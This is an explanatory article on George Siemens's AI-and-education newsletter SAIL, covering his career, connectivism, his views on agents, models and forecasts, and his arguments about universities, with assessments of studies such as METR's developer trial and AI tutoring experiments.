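# George Siemens's newsletter SAIL (Sensemaking, AI, and Learning)

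## What is SAIL, and who writes it?

Sensemaking, AI, and Learning (SAIL) is an email newsletter in which the education researcher George Siemens collects and comments on news about artificial intelligence, mainly for people who work in higher education. It began in October 2020, about two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It comes out on Buttondown, although some descriptions place it on Substack. The newest known issue appeared on 1 October 2025, so the newsletter may not reflect what Siemens thinks in December 2026.

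"Sensemaking" here means working out what is going on in a complex, changing situation, as distinct from knowing facts about it. SAIL is more or less a record of Siemens doing this. He gave an example in Alex Sarlin's podcast interview *What Should Universities Teach When AI Knows Everything?* (2026). A company releases a new AI model, and the next morning a person has to work out what it means and how it applies to their job. Siemens said he now spends more of each day on this than on the kind of learning he did at university.

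### Siemens's career

Siemens started out as a college teacher, and in the late 1990s he taught at Red River College in Winnipeg. In his keynote address *Moving beyond “Happy, but not hopeful”*, Siemens (2019) recalled that the college was the first in Canada to adopt an all-laptop programme. He was still teaching there and had not yet begun his doctorate when he wrote the paper that set out connectivism, the learning theory he is best known for.

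In 2008 Siemens and Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online learning, ran an open online course that people often call the first MOOC, or massive open online course. Campus Technology's *George Siemens to Lead Digital Learning Research at UT-Arlington* (2014) credits him only with "one of the first". The organisers wanted many voices rather than one lecturer, and they used a daily email to bring them together. That email is an obvious precedent for SAIL, which also gathers other people's work by email.

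Siemens later worked at Athabasca University in Alberta, and at the start of 2014 he moved to the University of Texas at Arlington to direct a new research lab on digital learning. There he also built a master's degree in learning analytics, the field that collects and analyses data about learners to understand and improve their learning. As an example of how slowly universities take in a new subject, he told Sarlin that getting the degree approved took five years and a document of about 500 pages. He was also the founding director of the Center for Change and Complexity in Learning at the University of South Australia, according to the ASU+GSV Summit's speaker biography, *Dr. George Siemens*.

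Siemens has been Chief AI and Innovation Officer at Southern New Hampshire University (SNHU) since 2025. Paul LeBlanc, then the university's president, was already assembling a small AI team around Siemens before stepping down in 2024, according to Times Higher Education's *Online pioneers begin urgent pursuit of value from AI*. The two later founded Matter and Space, an AI education venture that SNHU has since taken in-house (Downes, 2025), so biographies that give the venture as Siemens's employer are out of date. It is less clear whether he still holds his Australian professorship. A webinar notice from March 2025, *Reflections on AI in Education*, still listed it, but *Aotearoa AI Tertiary Network (ATAIN)* (2026), a blogger's notes on a talk he gave that February, calls him "Professor" without naming a university.

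In SAIL's *It's a Leadership Thing, All the Announcements, Environmental impact* (2025), Siemens listed the stages of his working life as open education, Web 2.0, learning analytics, MOOCs and now AI, and wrote that at each of them "the feeling has been one of the system must change". He had been arguing for an overhaul of universities for some two decades before he saw ChatGPT as a new reason for one.

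### Connectivism

Connectivism is the theory, developed by Siemens and Downes, that knowledge lies in networks of people and tools and that learning consists of forming and using those connections. Siemens's own experience prompted it. In the early 2000s he was teaching with online course software, and there was no good textbook on how to do it. Instead, he used an RSS reader, a program that gathers new posts from many websites in one place, to follow between 50 and 100 people around the world who blogged about educational technology.

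Suppose one of those bloggers explains how to set up a course site in Moodle, a widely used system, and another describes a similar attempt that failed. Each knows only part of the subject. On the usual account, Siemens learns something when he remembers a fact from one of the posts. Connectivism holds that a good part of what he knows lies in the set of subscriptions itself, so he knows more after replacing a blogger who is no longer useful with a better one, even if he has memorised nothing.

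He told Sarlin that he had just read a standard textbook on the psychology of learning and found that none of its theories described this experience, which was chaotic and followed no path from learning outcomes to teaching to assessment. From this he argued that systems of education grow up around an "architecture of information", meaning the ways people create, spread and check information in a given period. When that architecture changes, he said, education has to change too.

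AI fits into this scheme easily, perhaps too easily. One of the theory's original principles was that learning may reside in "non-human appliances", so a chatbot can join the network without any revision of the theory. People who reason this way also tend to look for intelligence in the network more than in any single person or model. Siemens told Sarlin that AI is "more of a connector than a node in some regards", because users bring their own questions, context and notes to it. He also said that he keeps meaning to write down how AI changes learning theory. He does not seem to have done so yet, and his remarks on the subject are best read as extensions of the 2005 theory.

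Siemens admits that connectivism has a fairly plain problem, which is that a network is of little use to someone who cannot follow the conversation. The MOOCs that Coursera and edX built around recorded lectures, with far less contact between learners, were not what he had wanted, but he came to think that he would be "an idiot" to deny that they gave people opportunities. In the podcast's example, a student in Madagascar may need a conventional introductory course before an expert forum makes any sense. So he still sees connected learning as the goal but accepts that many people will have to start elsewhere.

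The theory also has two authors, Siemens and Downes, who made different contributions. In February 2026 Downes welcomed a paper that examined their contributions separately before describing how they combine.

### History of the newsletter

Around 2020, Siemens was part of a group that bid unsuccessfully for a Centre of Excellence in Australia, a large national grant, to study how AI affects education. He wrote in SAIL's *Open (as in free) Online Conference* (2025) that work on the bid led to this newsletter, to a yearly online conference called Empowering Learners for the Age of AI, and to the Global Research Alliance for AI in Learning and Education (GRAILE), a membership network that runs seminars on the subject.

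SAIL's first issue, *Ethics, Dangers of AI, Brains and AI*, went out on 26 October 2020. Its main topic was whether AI resembles the human brain. It also described plans for a weekly newsletter on research and its implications, including interviews with AI experts. Two more issues followed in November, but the next didn't appear for eighteen months.

Siemens restarted SAIL on 30 May 2022 with the greeting "Welcome GRAILE members!" In that issue, *Data Collection, Ethics, Community* (2022), he gave the purpose as "systemic change and transformation" and remarked that AI was only the current language for it, as social media and Web 2.0 had been earlier. Most of the issue's opening reflects his background in learning analytics and concerns who holds the data that future teaching systems will need (largely technology companies, in his view) and whether outside researchers will be able to inspect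 it. A week later, in *AI Futures, Metaversity, AI Infrastructure, Social Credit* (2022), he wrote that the focus on AI was "not the entire point" and that what mattered was whatever AI would change most. In education, he took this to be how people relate to information and to one another.

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and the next issue of SAIL, on 8 December, was titled "This changes everything". Over the following months Siemens promised to write more often. For a while he did, and the SAIL archive lists ten issues for April and May 2023. By the summer the pace had dropped again, and after 16 November 2023 he published nothing for five months. When he came back in April 2024, he called SAIL a "when I feel like it" newsletter and said he was "learning to be better". Five weeks later he stopped for another seven months.

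| Year | Issues | First and last issue |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 26 October to 16 November |
| 2021 | 0 | none |
| 2022 | 15 | 30 May to 27 December |
| 2023 | 29 | 3 January to 16 November |
| 2024 | 5 | 13 April to 23 May |
| 2025 | 34 | 3 January to 1 October (latest known) |

The counts up to the end of 2023 are reliable. Siemens numbered the issue of 20 November 2022 as the sixteenth, which agrees with the SAIL archive. *AI Pedagogy Project, metaLAB (at) Harvard*, a post by an education blogger, gives the last issue of 2023 as number 47, which matches the total of the first four rows. The figure for 2025 is less certain. Seventeen issues appeared between 3 January and 5 May, and fourteen more have known dates between then and 1 October. The remaining three are inferred from the SAIL archive, whose division into pages of twenty implies 86 issues in all. They may have appeared in the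 summer of 2025 or after October.

Even so, 2025 was the busiest year, ahead of 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. Coverage is dense for the first half of 2023 and most of 2025, but SAIL has no record of how Siemens reacted to the AI news of late 2024 as it happened.

Siemens narrowed his intended audience over the same period. In 2022 and 2023 he usually described the newsletter's subject as AI in "education" or "learning". In April 2024 he named higher education as his main audience, and most 2025 issues open with a similar line. Much of the advice suits university leaders better than instructors.

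### How an issue is built

SAIL's issue of 14 July 2025, *Things we know, Knowledge graphs. And Agents*, is typical. (Siemens dated it 13 July; the archive's dates are often a day or two later than his.) It opens with a short reflection on the gap between the hype about AI and the practical work of building courses and software with it, and with five numbered points about what has become clearer. It then lists seven items under the heading "AI and Learning" and five on AI technology in general.

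Two of the entries on learning amount to short essays. In one, Siemens argues that universities will need AI engineers who work alongside faculty, and he names the skills they should have. Most of the other entries consist of a link, sometimes a quotation, and a sentence or two of judgement. The judgement can be a single word. He adds "Yes" to a quoted claim that AI will automate whatever people can measure, and "Ouch" to a study that found software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools.

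Later issues mostly follow this pattern, but Siemens occasionally skips the reflection and goes straight to the links, and the issue of 3 September 2025 is only an invitation to his conference. He also reports on the AI learning platform he has been helping to build since about April 2023. He is open about this work, but it may influence his advice that universities build their own AI products.

### What link commentary can show

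The newsletter format lets Siemens respond quickly to news and return to the same subject. He wrote about Kimi K2, an openly available Chinese model, within days of its launch in July 2025, and again in each of the next two issues. On 29 July, in SAIL's *Claude Code, Obsidian, Robots* (2025), he explained that he kept returning to it because other people were neglecting it. Readers can see his opinion settle over two weeks, which they couldn't do in a finished essay.

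It is much weaker evidence of what he would defend at length. "Ouch" expresses surprise at the developer study, but Siemens doesn't say who the developers were, how many took part or what they were working on, so readers can't tell whether he thought the result would hold elsewhere. He also doesn't endorse everything he links to. In the same issue, he says a paper on the economics of AI is not great but recommends it because he wants readers to think about the questions in it.

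His one-word comments can mislead in the other direction too. On 29 July he linked to a piece that predicted the collapse of higher education and quoted its question about what a degree is worth once students use AI to do assignments and faculty use it to grade them. His only comment was "Yup." It seems more likely that he was agreeing that the question is fair than predicting collapse himself, since seven weeks later, in SAIL's *Building AI University, Anxiety, Mixed results?, AI Use* (2025), he described himself as "deeply enamored with higher education".

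In some entries it is hard to tell whether an opinion is Siemens's own or a summary of the linked article. One example is the statement in that September issue that resistance to AI will become the largest social activist movement in history. It is his own view, since he makes nearly the same prediction and gives reasons for it in an interview, Allison's *George Siemens on Why Universities Must Stop Outsourcing AI*.

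Siemens's opening reflections and the claims he repeats from issue to issue deserve the most weight. In SAIL's *Meeker AI Trends, Fluency, Model Use, Data Centers* (2025), he called himself "a broken record" for saying that universities must build AI products as well as buy them. He says it again in September and to Allison, so it is clearly a settled view, at least for 2025. His views may change, since he told Sarlin that he likes to work on a subject for about five years and then drop it, because otherwise "you spend your time defending previous ideas".

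Siemens himself seems to have found the format limiting. In September 2025 he told subscribers that he had revived his blog, where he planned a long series of posts on what he had learned from two and a half years of building an AI system for universities.

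## How does SAIL judge new models, agents and the pace of AI progress?

Siemens has expected AI to transform education ever since ChatGPT came out, even during lulls in the news, but he has changed his view of where the useful progress would come from. In 2023 he wrote mainly about large language models (LLMs), the AI systems trained on large amounts of text behind ChatGPT and Claude. By 2025 he was more interested in agents, which use tools and take a series of steps towards a goal instead of only answering a prompt.

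### From ChatGPT to agents

In SAIL's issue of 8 December 2022, "This changes everything", Siemens opens by recalling three times in his life when he felt that something huge was under way. The latest was presumably the release of ChatGPT eight days earlier.

By mid-February 2023, press enthusiasm for AI had cooled. LLMs made obvious mistakes, and Google and Microsoft had both just had a week of bad publicity. In SAIL's *Cooling hype?, Leadership Development, AI Workshops* (2023), Siemens called this "a pause only". He thought that progress in AI was broader than LLMs, but he also cited media hype and venture capital, which are better reasons to expect more attention than to expect better models. The pause was short. OpenAI released GPT-4 the following month, and Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* later described GPT-4 as a step change over GPT-3.

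In April, in SAIL's *Everything changes*, Siemens granted that educators had good reason to be sceptical that AI would change education, having heard the same promise about the iPhone, learning management systems and MOOCs. He argued that each of those had affected one part of education while the other parts held it in place, whereas AI affects all the parts at once. "This time I believe it," he wrote. In May, in SAIL's *AI hype and the reality of systems change*, he mentioned a linguist friend who would class him as an "AI-hypester".

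When ChatGPT's usage fell in July 2023, Siemens wondered whether summer holidays or new competitors were the cause. He wrote in SAIL's *AI Policy, Top Startups, ChatGPT Use Drops* that the hype had slowed but "the reality hasn't changed". The conditions he listed were all about education, for example that AI would kill the essay and that nobody could reliably detect AI-written text. He didn't include whether the models were still improving, which is a gap in judging the pace of AI progress, but his argument doesn't depend much on that pace. In March 2025, he wrote in SAIL's *GenAI and Feedback, Loneliness,Jobs, AI and LMS* that existing models would be enough for "entirely new approaches to learning" even if progress peaked that day.

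Siemens did not think AI progress had peaked. SAIL's *Gearing up for 2025* (2025) describes AI advances speeding up in December 2024, as Google and OpenAI took turns announcing new capabilities. Four days later, in *Agents, Agents, Agents*, he wrote that probably no trend in AI would be "more substantive this year than agents". In February, in *Halted Innovation* (2025), he compared the daily flow of new applications to the web of the early 2000s. By September, in *Labor* (2025), he found that announcements of advances were "getting mundane", apparently meaning that they had become frequent.

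### The five points of July 2025

The issue of 14 July 2025 has the nearest thing to a summary of Siemens's position. He thought five things were becoming clearer:

1. Technology creates problems that only more technology can solve.
2. AI can do basic cognitive tasks such as writing, coding and making images, which moves some knowledge work up at least one level of abstraction.
3. AI has significant limitations and is too unreliable to use without supports, "currently".
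4. The value of today's AI will depend on the infrastructure that universities build around it.
5. The "agent stack" is the area that universities most urgently need to figure out.

The second and third points may look contradictory, but a system can be able to do a task without doing it dependably. Suppose an AI system writes good feedback on nine essays out of ten and misreads the tenth. A lecturer who used to write all the feedback now has the more abstract job of deciding what good feedback is and finding the bad one. If nobody does that job, every tenth student gets wrong advice. The fourth and fifth points follow from this, since the infrastructure is what would catch the error. (The first point is much more sweeping, and Siemens gives no argument for it.)

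The third point is a forecast as well as a complaint, because "currently" implies that the problem will pass, though no date is given. A better model may therefore make the supports unnecessary, which is a difficulty for anyone building them. Siemens described his own team's rule for this in SAIL (2025), the untitled issue of 11 April. If better AI improves the product, the team has the right focus, and if better AI threatens the product, the team should rethink it.

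Siemens was still thinking in terms of tasks in February 2026. According to the abstract of his talk in *Aotearoa AI Tertiary Network (ATAIN)*, he would examine which tasks "now done by humans" suit AI best.

### How the agents are supposed to work

Siemens takes his definition of an agent from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook. An agent has to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. He applies this definition in SAIL's January issue and finds that most so-called agents on the market were tools wrapped around GPT, Gemini or Claude, and were closer to prompts than to agents.

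Siemens's agent stack consists of an LLM, memory and discrete tasks. The LLM interprets what a student writes and produces a response. Memory keeps information that the model would otherwise lose between conversations, such as that the student has already failed the same quiz twice. Each agent does only one task, such as marking. The list leaves out the tools that an agent uses, such as a search engine or a gradebook, though Siemens had recommended a Google white paper that covers them.

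Siemens gives two reasons for using many agents in education rather than one powerful model. The first is that teaching consists of several different activities. An online shop may need an agent only to check its inventory, he wrote in SAIL on 23 May 2025, whereas education needs agents that teach, assess, create content and direct students to resources. The second reason is technical. In SAIL's *Agents (still), Are we getting realistic?* (2025), he ruled out "one model to rule them all", at least until developers solve the problems of memory and context size (how much text a model can take into account at once).

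Dividing the work creates a new problem, which is that each agent knows only part of what has happened. Imagine a first-year statistics student who works night shifts at a hospital and has three agents:

- The tutor discovers that she confuses standard deviation with standard error. It spends two evenings on the difference, using hospital waiting times as the example, and postpones the unit on regression.
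- The assessor, which knows only the syllabus, sets a quiz on regression. She fails.
- The adviser sees the failed quiz and a week of missed morning sessions, and suggests that she drop the course.

Each agent has done its own job sensibly, but together they have given a student who is making progress a reason to leave. Siemens favours context engineering as the remedy, which means choosing what information a model receives at each step to do its task well. Before the assessor writes the quiz, the system should give it a record of what the tutor has covered and postponed. The adviser needs the same record, plus the shift pattern. Neither needs the full transcript of two evenings' tutoring, which would take up limited context and might contain things the student told the tutor in confidence. Some component also has to decide which agent receives what information and which acts next. Developers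 call this orchestration, and Siemens expected it to be "key".

In June 2025 two AI companies published seemingly opposite advice on multi-agent systems. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, told developers not to build them, arguing that agents working separately make conflicting decisions, so every action should take account of all the relevant decisions made elsewhere in the system. Anthropic, which makes Claude, described a research system in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. Siemens thought the disagreement was mostly superficial, because both companies treated context engineering as the main solution.

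Siemens's summary fairly describes what the articles share, but it leaves out a difference that matters for teaching. Anthropic's searches can run in parallel because one rarely depends on another. Anthropic also warned that multi-agent systems were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another. Tutoring, assessing and advising one student look a lot like that kind of work, so the articles support using a single agent, or a few tightly coordinated ones, more than Siemens's summary suggests.

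He did take the risk of failure seriously. In March he recommended a paper on why multi-agent systems fail as "an excellent starting point" for people building educational products. In SAIL (2025), the untitled issue of 26 April, he discussed the choice between setting a process in advance and letting an agent decide. He argued that a bad choice matters more in education because it can do lasting damage to learning, whereas a bad shopping agent only irritates someone buying shoes.

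The agents of early 2025 were also not very good. The January issue cites a benchmark of real-world tasks on which agents succeeded only 24% of the time, often failing for lack of social skills or common sense. When OpenAI launched Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, Siemens tried it. He reported in SAIL's *Systems, but still about those agents* that it could find a vegetarian recipe and order the groceries, but was too experimental to be broadly useful. Two months later he was still struggling to find value in it. He didn't describe agents as starting to do things that people do every day until the latest known issue, SAIL's *Conference, Comet, Agents* (2025), where his example was OpenAI's shopping agents.

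### New models

Most model releases get a sentence or two in SAIL, often about who is ahead. Claude 4 got a few short remarks in May 2025, mostly about a worrying safety post from Anthropic. Siemens wrote more about Google's Gemini 2.5. In *AI Products, America still winning, Call for Papers, Agents* (2025), he wrote that Google was winning the AI race because it had the computing power, the data and the best models, even though a new image generator from OpenAI had taken all the attention that week.

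In the same entry he remarked that benchmarks were becoming "rather meaningless". He gave a reason in May, in SAIL's *Transmutation, Assessment, Robots* (2025), when researchers criticised Chatbot Arena, then the best-known leaderboard. Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, explains that users submit a prompt and choose between answers from two anonymous models, and that their choices produce a ranking like the one used in chess. A company that can test its models there beforehand can tune them to what voters like, which raises their scores even if the models are no better at anything else.

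Siemens kept citing leaderboards. A month later he reported that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro led "roughly all the benchmarks", and he described a Chinese video model by its place on a ranking. He was similarly quick to accept that GPT-5 was "better than humans" at medical reasoning. GPT-5 divided opinion when it came out in August 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, called the early results a mixed bag, although the model topped the main leaderboards. The Center for AI Safety did not consider it a step change.

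Siemens judged models for his own work from experience. On 6 June he wrote in SAIL that getting to know models is like learning which teammates are most helpful with which tasks. He was moving towards Claude and Gemini at the time, but thought ChatGPT remembered past conversations best.

His commentary on Chinese models, mostly open ones that anyone can download and run, has held up better than his use of benchmarks. In January 2025 he called DeepSeek's reasoning model possibly the biggest news of the year, and good for everyone who uses models without developing them. In early May he ranked Alibaba's Qwen3 as the top open model, and by the end of that month he wrote in SAIL's *Jobs. Beingness* (2025) that the best open models were coming from China. Willison (2025) called this "undeniable" two months later, after Kimi K2 and several other Chinese models came out in July. Siemens had compared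 Kimi K2's importance for agents to DeepSeek's for reasoning, and CSET thought Kimi K2 was probably the best open model in the world.

By mid-2026 many American companies were using such models. China AI Dispatch's *The Trade Down* cites a survey in which 47% of decision-makers at large US firms had used a Chinese model for at least one purpose. According to Spyglass's *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*, one study estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months the year before.

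When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% in June 2025, Siemens joked in SAIL's *The Backlash, On Device AI, A gentle singularity* (2025) that cheaper LLMs had joined death and taxes as a certainty. A year later, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end* that business leaders were having to confront what they spent on AI. Total spending can rise even as the price of each call to a model falls, because an agent may make hundreds of calls to finish one task. A university that budgets for three agents per student should probably worry more about its total spending than about the price per call.

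### The developer study

In July 2025, Siemens responded "Ouch" to a study by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

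Tasks took the programmers 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. This doesn't show that AI slows down programmers in general. The sample was small, and these programmers knew their code unusually well, so AI could help them less than it could help a newcomer.

The experts felt they were working faster when they were working more slowly. That misperception is more awkward for SAIL than the slowdown itself, because Siemens judges models largely by how helpful they feel in use.

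METR began a larger study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original group now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates included no effect and a small slowdown. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many participants had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where it helped most. It thought the true speed-up was likely to be larger. On this narrow question, it was therefore reasonable for Siemens to write "currently".

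### Forecasts

Siemens correctly predicted that agents would be the main trend of 2025, but others made similar predictions. Stanford HAI's *Predictions for AI in 2025* reports that experts at the university's AI institute expected teams of specialised agents to be a major trend.

In May 2025 Siemens wrote that the world was in the middle of agents, and that multimedia would come next, then wearables and virtual reality, and finally robots. He recommended an overview of robotics so that readers could "prepare for 2027", with a smiley. That was a year later than his January forecast that 2026 would be "all about robots".

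So far the sequence has been untidy. Multimedia arrived alongside agents, with Google's Veo 3 video model that same month and OpenAI's Sora 2 in the autumn. Siemens predicted in June that Hollywood's key talent would shift from actors to coders, and he greeted Sora 2 with "Damn." But OpenAI then shut Sora down, according to the 31 March edition of the daily news digest Best Practice AI (2026). Video generation continued, but its progress was less smooth than he expected. Siemens called smart glasses a "fantastic" learning tool in SAIL's *Only now matters, New Tools, Wellness* (2025), but wearables do not seem to have displaced agents as the centre of attention in 2026.

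Robots did not dominate 2026 either, though they still could in 2027. Some were already at work when Siemens set out the sequence. At the end of May 2025, he linked in SAIL to reports that Hyundai was rolling out thousands of robots and that BMW had been doing so as well. A week later, he wrote there that he was "rather stunned" by how many of Waymo's driverless cars he had seen in San Francisco, and cited a figure of more than 50 million driverless miles for the company.

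Siemens only links to or quotes the other forecasts in SAIL, so they should not be judged as his own. The best known is from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in June 2025 that agents capable of real cognitive work had arrived, that systems able to find novel insights would probably follow in 2026, and that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. Siemens had published a similar sequence a month earlier, but without the step about novel insights.

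In March 2025 Siemens shared, without comment, a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would write 90% of software code within three to six months. The prediction was too early for the industry as a whole. Siemens expressed doubt about a claim, which he attributed to "hypesters", that robots would fully staff Amazon within five years. But when he linked to a forecast of three billion humanoid robots in less than thirty years, he wrote that the number "feels really low to me".

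## What does SAIL say about learning and the future of universities?

Siemens thinks that AI changes what universities are for. He doesn't set out the whole argument in one place, but most of it is in two issues of SAIL from 2025, those of 3 May and 1 October. It has four steps:

1. AI is driving the cost of generic course content towards zero.
2. LLMs can recast that content for each student, so teaching can start from the student instead of the material.
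3. Knowing things matters less than being able to make sense of complex situations.
4. Education should therefore shift "from epistemology to ontology", from what people know to who they become.

### From cheap content to "becoming"

The first step has the most support. Siemens wrote in SAIL in May that students should pay nothing for generic content, with an exception for specialised games and virtual reality. His best example is the language-learning company Duolingo, which took twelve years to develop its first 100 courses. It then added 148 in about a year by building a base course and using AI to adapt it to other languages.

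Cheaply produced content still needs checking, and Duolingo said it would accept "occasional small hits on quality" for the sake of speed. Somebody also has to decide what a course should cover, so Siemens probably went too far when he wrote in SAIL in February 2025 that course design "should cost about zero". *The Current State of Play*, a 2026 article he co-wrote for EDUCAUSE Review, a magazine about technology in higher education, mentions an online provider that replaced a content team of twenty with two people and AI. That is a huge saving, but the provider still has to pay two people. The team cut is also hard to reconcile with his remark in SAIL in June 2025 that this was a "golden age for designers in education".

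The second step depends on what SAIL calls transmutation, an LLM's ability to recast the same content for a different learner, style or medium. Siemens says an LLM needs only a sentence or two of instructions to explain AI to a farmer or adapt to a student with ADHD. He was still using the word in 2026, when he told Sarlin about turning his own papers into presentations. He knows that material and can see whether the slides are right, but a learner often can't judge what an LLM produces. Suppose an LLM tells the farmer that training a neural network is like saving seed from the best plants each year. The comparison is easy to follow but misleading, because training normally adjusts a single network little by little to reduce its errors, and the farmer has no way of noticing the mistake. A tutor also most needs to find out what a learner has misunderstood, and knowing that someone farms reveals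 very little about that.

For the third step, Siemens names three abilities he expects to matter more than knowing things: sensemaking, meaning-making and wayfinding. He admits that their components are "yet to be defined". The danger is that AI will become good at these too. Siemens uses the term "cognitive escalation" for people moving up to more complex work as AI takes over simpler work, and he told Allison he worries this will never stop, because AI keeps advancing towards each new layer. If he is right, a university that reorganises itself around sensemaking may soon have to reorganise again.

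In the October issue of SAIL, Siemens used the terms epistemology (the study of knowledge) and ontology (the study of being) to say that education's emphasis would move towards human development, though traditional knowledge would still be needed as a foundation. He had written about "becoming" as early as 2023, in SAIL's *Change vs Becoming, AI Lecture Series*, when he asked what the education sector was becoming. By 2025 he was asking that question about the student.

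This last step is the weakest. It isn't obvious that universities are better at forming character than families, friends or religious communities are. Employers will also still want people who know things. Siemens agrees, and told Sarlin that Google is unlikely to hire someone who knows no Python but is "a delight to work with", so graduates will need technical skills alongside well-being and the ability to work with others. His proposal therefore looks more like a change in how much universities emphasize each of these than a change in their purpose.

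### "The Memory Paradox"

The best case against the third step is *The Memory Paradox* (Oakley, Johnston and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people who rely heavily on looking things up never build the knowledge they need to think well.

Their explanation starts with two memory systems. One holds facts people can consciously recall, and the other holds skills that have become automatic. Expertise often involves practising until knowledge moves from the first system to the second. Each act of recall strengthens a memory and links it to others, and these links gradually form schemata, the mental frameworks people use to interpret anything new. Someone who asks a chatbot skips the recall. In their example, a student who remembers that an AI can explain photosynthesis has not remembered how plants turn sunlight into energy. Such a student also has little to check the AI's explanation against.

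The chapter reviews other people's research. The benefit of recalling material over rereading it is well established, but the argument about IQ is much weaker. Average scores rose for decades, a trend known as the Flynn effect, and then levelled off or fell in several rich countries. Oakley and colleagues attribute this partly to schools giving up memorisation and to people's reliance on devices. They accept that many other things influence IQ, and these two changes happening at roughly the same time as the change in scores isn't enough to separate their effects from the others. Johnston, Oakley and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in the version of the abstract published through a New Zealand think tank, which offers "the first neuroscience-based explanation" of the decline.

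*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that tests the worry about outsourcing more directly. High-school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it. A version limited to tutoring-style guidance did not lower exam scores. The results support the worry but also suggest that the tool's design matters a lot.

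Siemens replied in SAIL on 13 June 2025. He called the chapter "the perfect paper if our knowledge needs were as stable as 1970s" and wrote that today "the system, the network, is intelligence", which is connectivism applied to AI. He argued that modern society can handle so much complexity because it stores and reuses information outside people's heads, and that a theory of learning has to take account of this. He granted that the chapter raises important questions about what it means to know.

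His reply mostly misses the point, because it is about what a society can do and the chapter is about what one person can do. Suppose an AI summary states that a drug halves the risk of a disease, when the risk has fallen from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000. A reader who understands the difference between relative and absolute risk will ask for the numbers, but a reader who doesn't won't know there is anything to ask. The answer is in the network, but she has to know enough to look for it, so what she already knows is part of sensemaking. Siemens later came close to saying this when he told Sarlin that people who come to AI "without answers, without hypothesis" are missing the real opportunity. It is hard to form a hypothesis about a subject one knows nothing about.

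He has a better point about which knowledge is worth the effort to remember. Oakley and colleagues show why people need to remember a good deal, but that doesn't settle what they should remember, and AI may well change the answer.

### The model in EDUCAUSE Review

Siemens and five co-authors proposed a replacement for the current system in a series of articles in EDUCAUSE Review, beginning with *The AI Tsunami Is Here* (2025). Four of the six, including Siemens and LeBlanc, worked at Matter and Space at the time.

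They describe an ordinary course as three channels of communication. The instructor gives students a great deal of material, students give back much less in quizzes and essays, and the instructor gives even less feedback on that work. Their alternative is "interactionalism", in which students learn through two-way conversation with AI agents. Students practise asking questions and exercising judgement, and learn to design their own agents. Instructors spend their time on discussion and mentoring.

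The most practical part is about assessment. A ten-minute conversation often shows whether a student understands a subject, but a lecturer with 200 students would need more than 33 hours to speak with each of them, while AI agents could hold all of these conversations. Siemens told Allison that AI can assess well when it has a clear rubric, especially for feedback during a course, but that people should make the high-stakes decisions.

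Downes called the second article in the series "decent" in his daily newsletter, OLDaily (2025), but expected that interactive materials would often slow him down when he didn't need to talk to anyone.

The third article, EDUCAUSE Review's *From Personalized to Precision Learning* (2025), describes precision learning, which means designing the entire experience around one student's goals, gaps and circumstances. It concedes that earlier teaching innovations fell short of their promises, but suggests that modern data systems, combined profiles of each learner and AI may justify setting aside "our collective skepticism". The 2026 article sensibly warns that students who each have a fully individual course may end up with little in common.

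### How SAIL handles research on learning

In SAIL, Siemens tends to link to research with striking results and seldom explains how researchers got them. In January 2025, he quoted a finding that students learned "more than twice as much in less time" with an AI tutor as in an active-learning class. The finding appears to come from an experiment by Kestin and colleagues, which Oreopoulos and Low also describe. Harvard undergraduates took two physics lessons, one with an AI tutor built for that course and one in class, and sat a test immediately after each. The result is impressive, but tests taken so soon give little indication of what students would remember at the end of a semester.

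In June, Siemens linked in SAIL to a long video about AI in schools called "2 Sigma in 2 hours". He wrote that students in the programme outperform most students in traditional settings, and that its organisers attribute this mainly to personalisation. He didn't say how the programme chose its students or whom it compared them with, and without that information nobody can tell how much the teaching contributed. The video's title seems to allude to the psychologist Benjamin Bloom's famous 1984 claim that one-to-one tutoring raises results by two standard deviations. Oreopoulos and Low put the average effect of human tutoring in randomised studies at about 0.3 standard deviations.

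Siemens also follows Anthropic's reports on how people use Claude. In SAIL on 1 September 2025, he described one about higher education, in which the uses included preparing course content, research and assessment. Reports like this can show that a practice is spreading, but not that anybody learns more, and they come from the company that sells the product. Siemens mostly uses them to show what is spreading, but he takes one educator's remark about having to "totally change how I teach" as a sign of where universities are heading.

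The entry on AI feedback in the May issue is only a quotation from a paper's abstract. The paper proposes that people and AI should produce feedback together and lists steps for doing so, but the quoted passage reports no test of whether the approach works. Siemens does include less welcome findings, such as a study he quoted in February in which people with more confidence in generative AI did less critical thinking. He then explained that he reads a paper himself, gets a summary from Gemini, listens to an AI-made audio version and discusses it with ChatGPT.

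### The tutor trials of 2026

Two randomised trials published in 2026 are a better test of AI tutoring than the studies Siemens cited in 2025. Both took place in schools, so they bear only indirectly on his hopes for universities.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. Researchers randomly chose half the classrooms in each school and grade to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature, which mostly asks students questions instead of giving them answers. Teachers used it in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Average scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations more than in the other classrooms, roughly enough to move a student from the 50th to the 60th percentile. The plausible range was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was testing its own product, but it registered its analysis plan in advance and paid an outside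 organisation to write the tests.

This supports using AI in classrooms more strongly than it supports precision learning. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and their teachers wrote the opening prompts and led a class discussion afterwards. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained the most, whereas the EDUCAUSE Review article predicts that precision learning will be especially valuable for students the present system serves badly.

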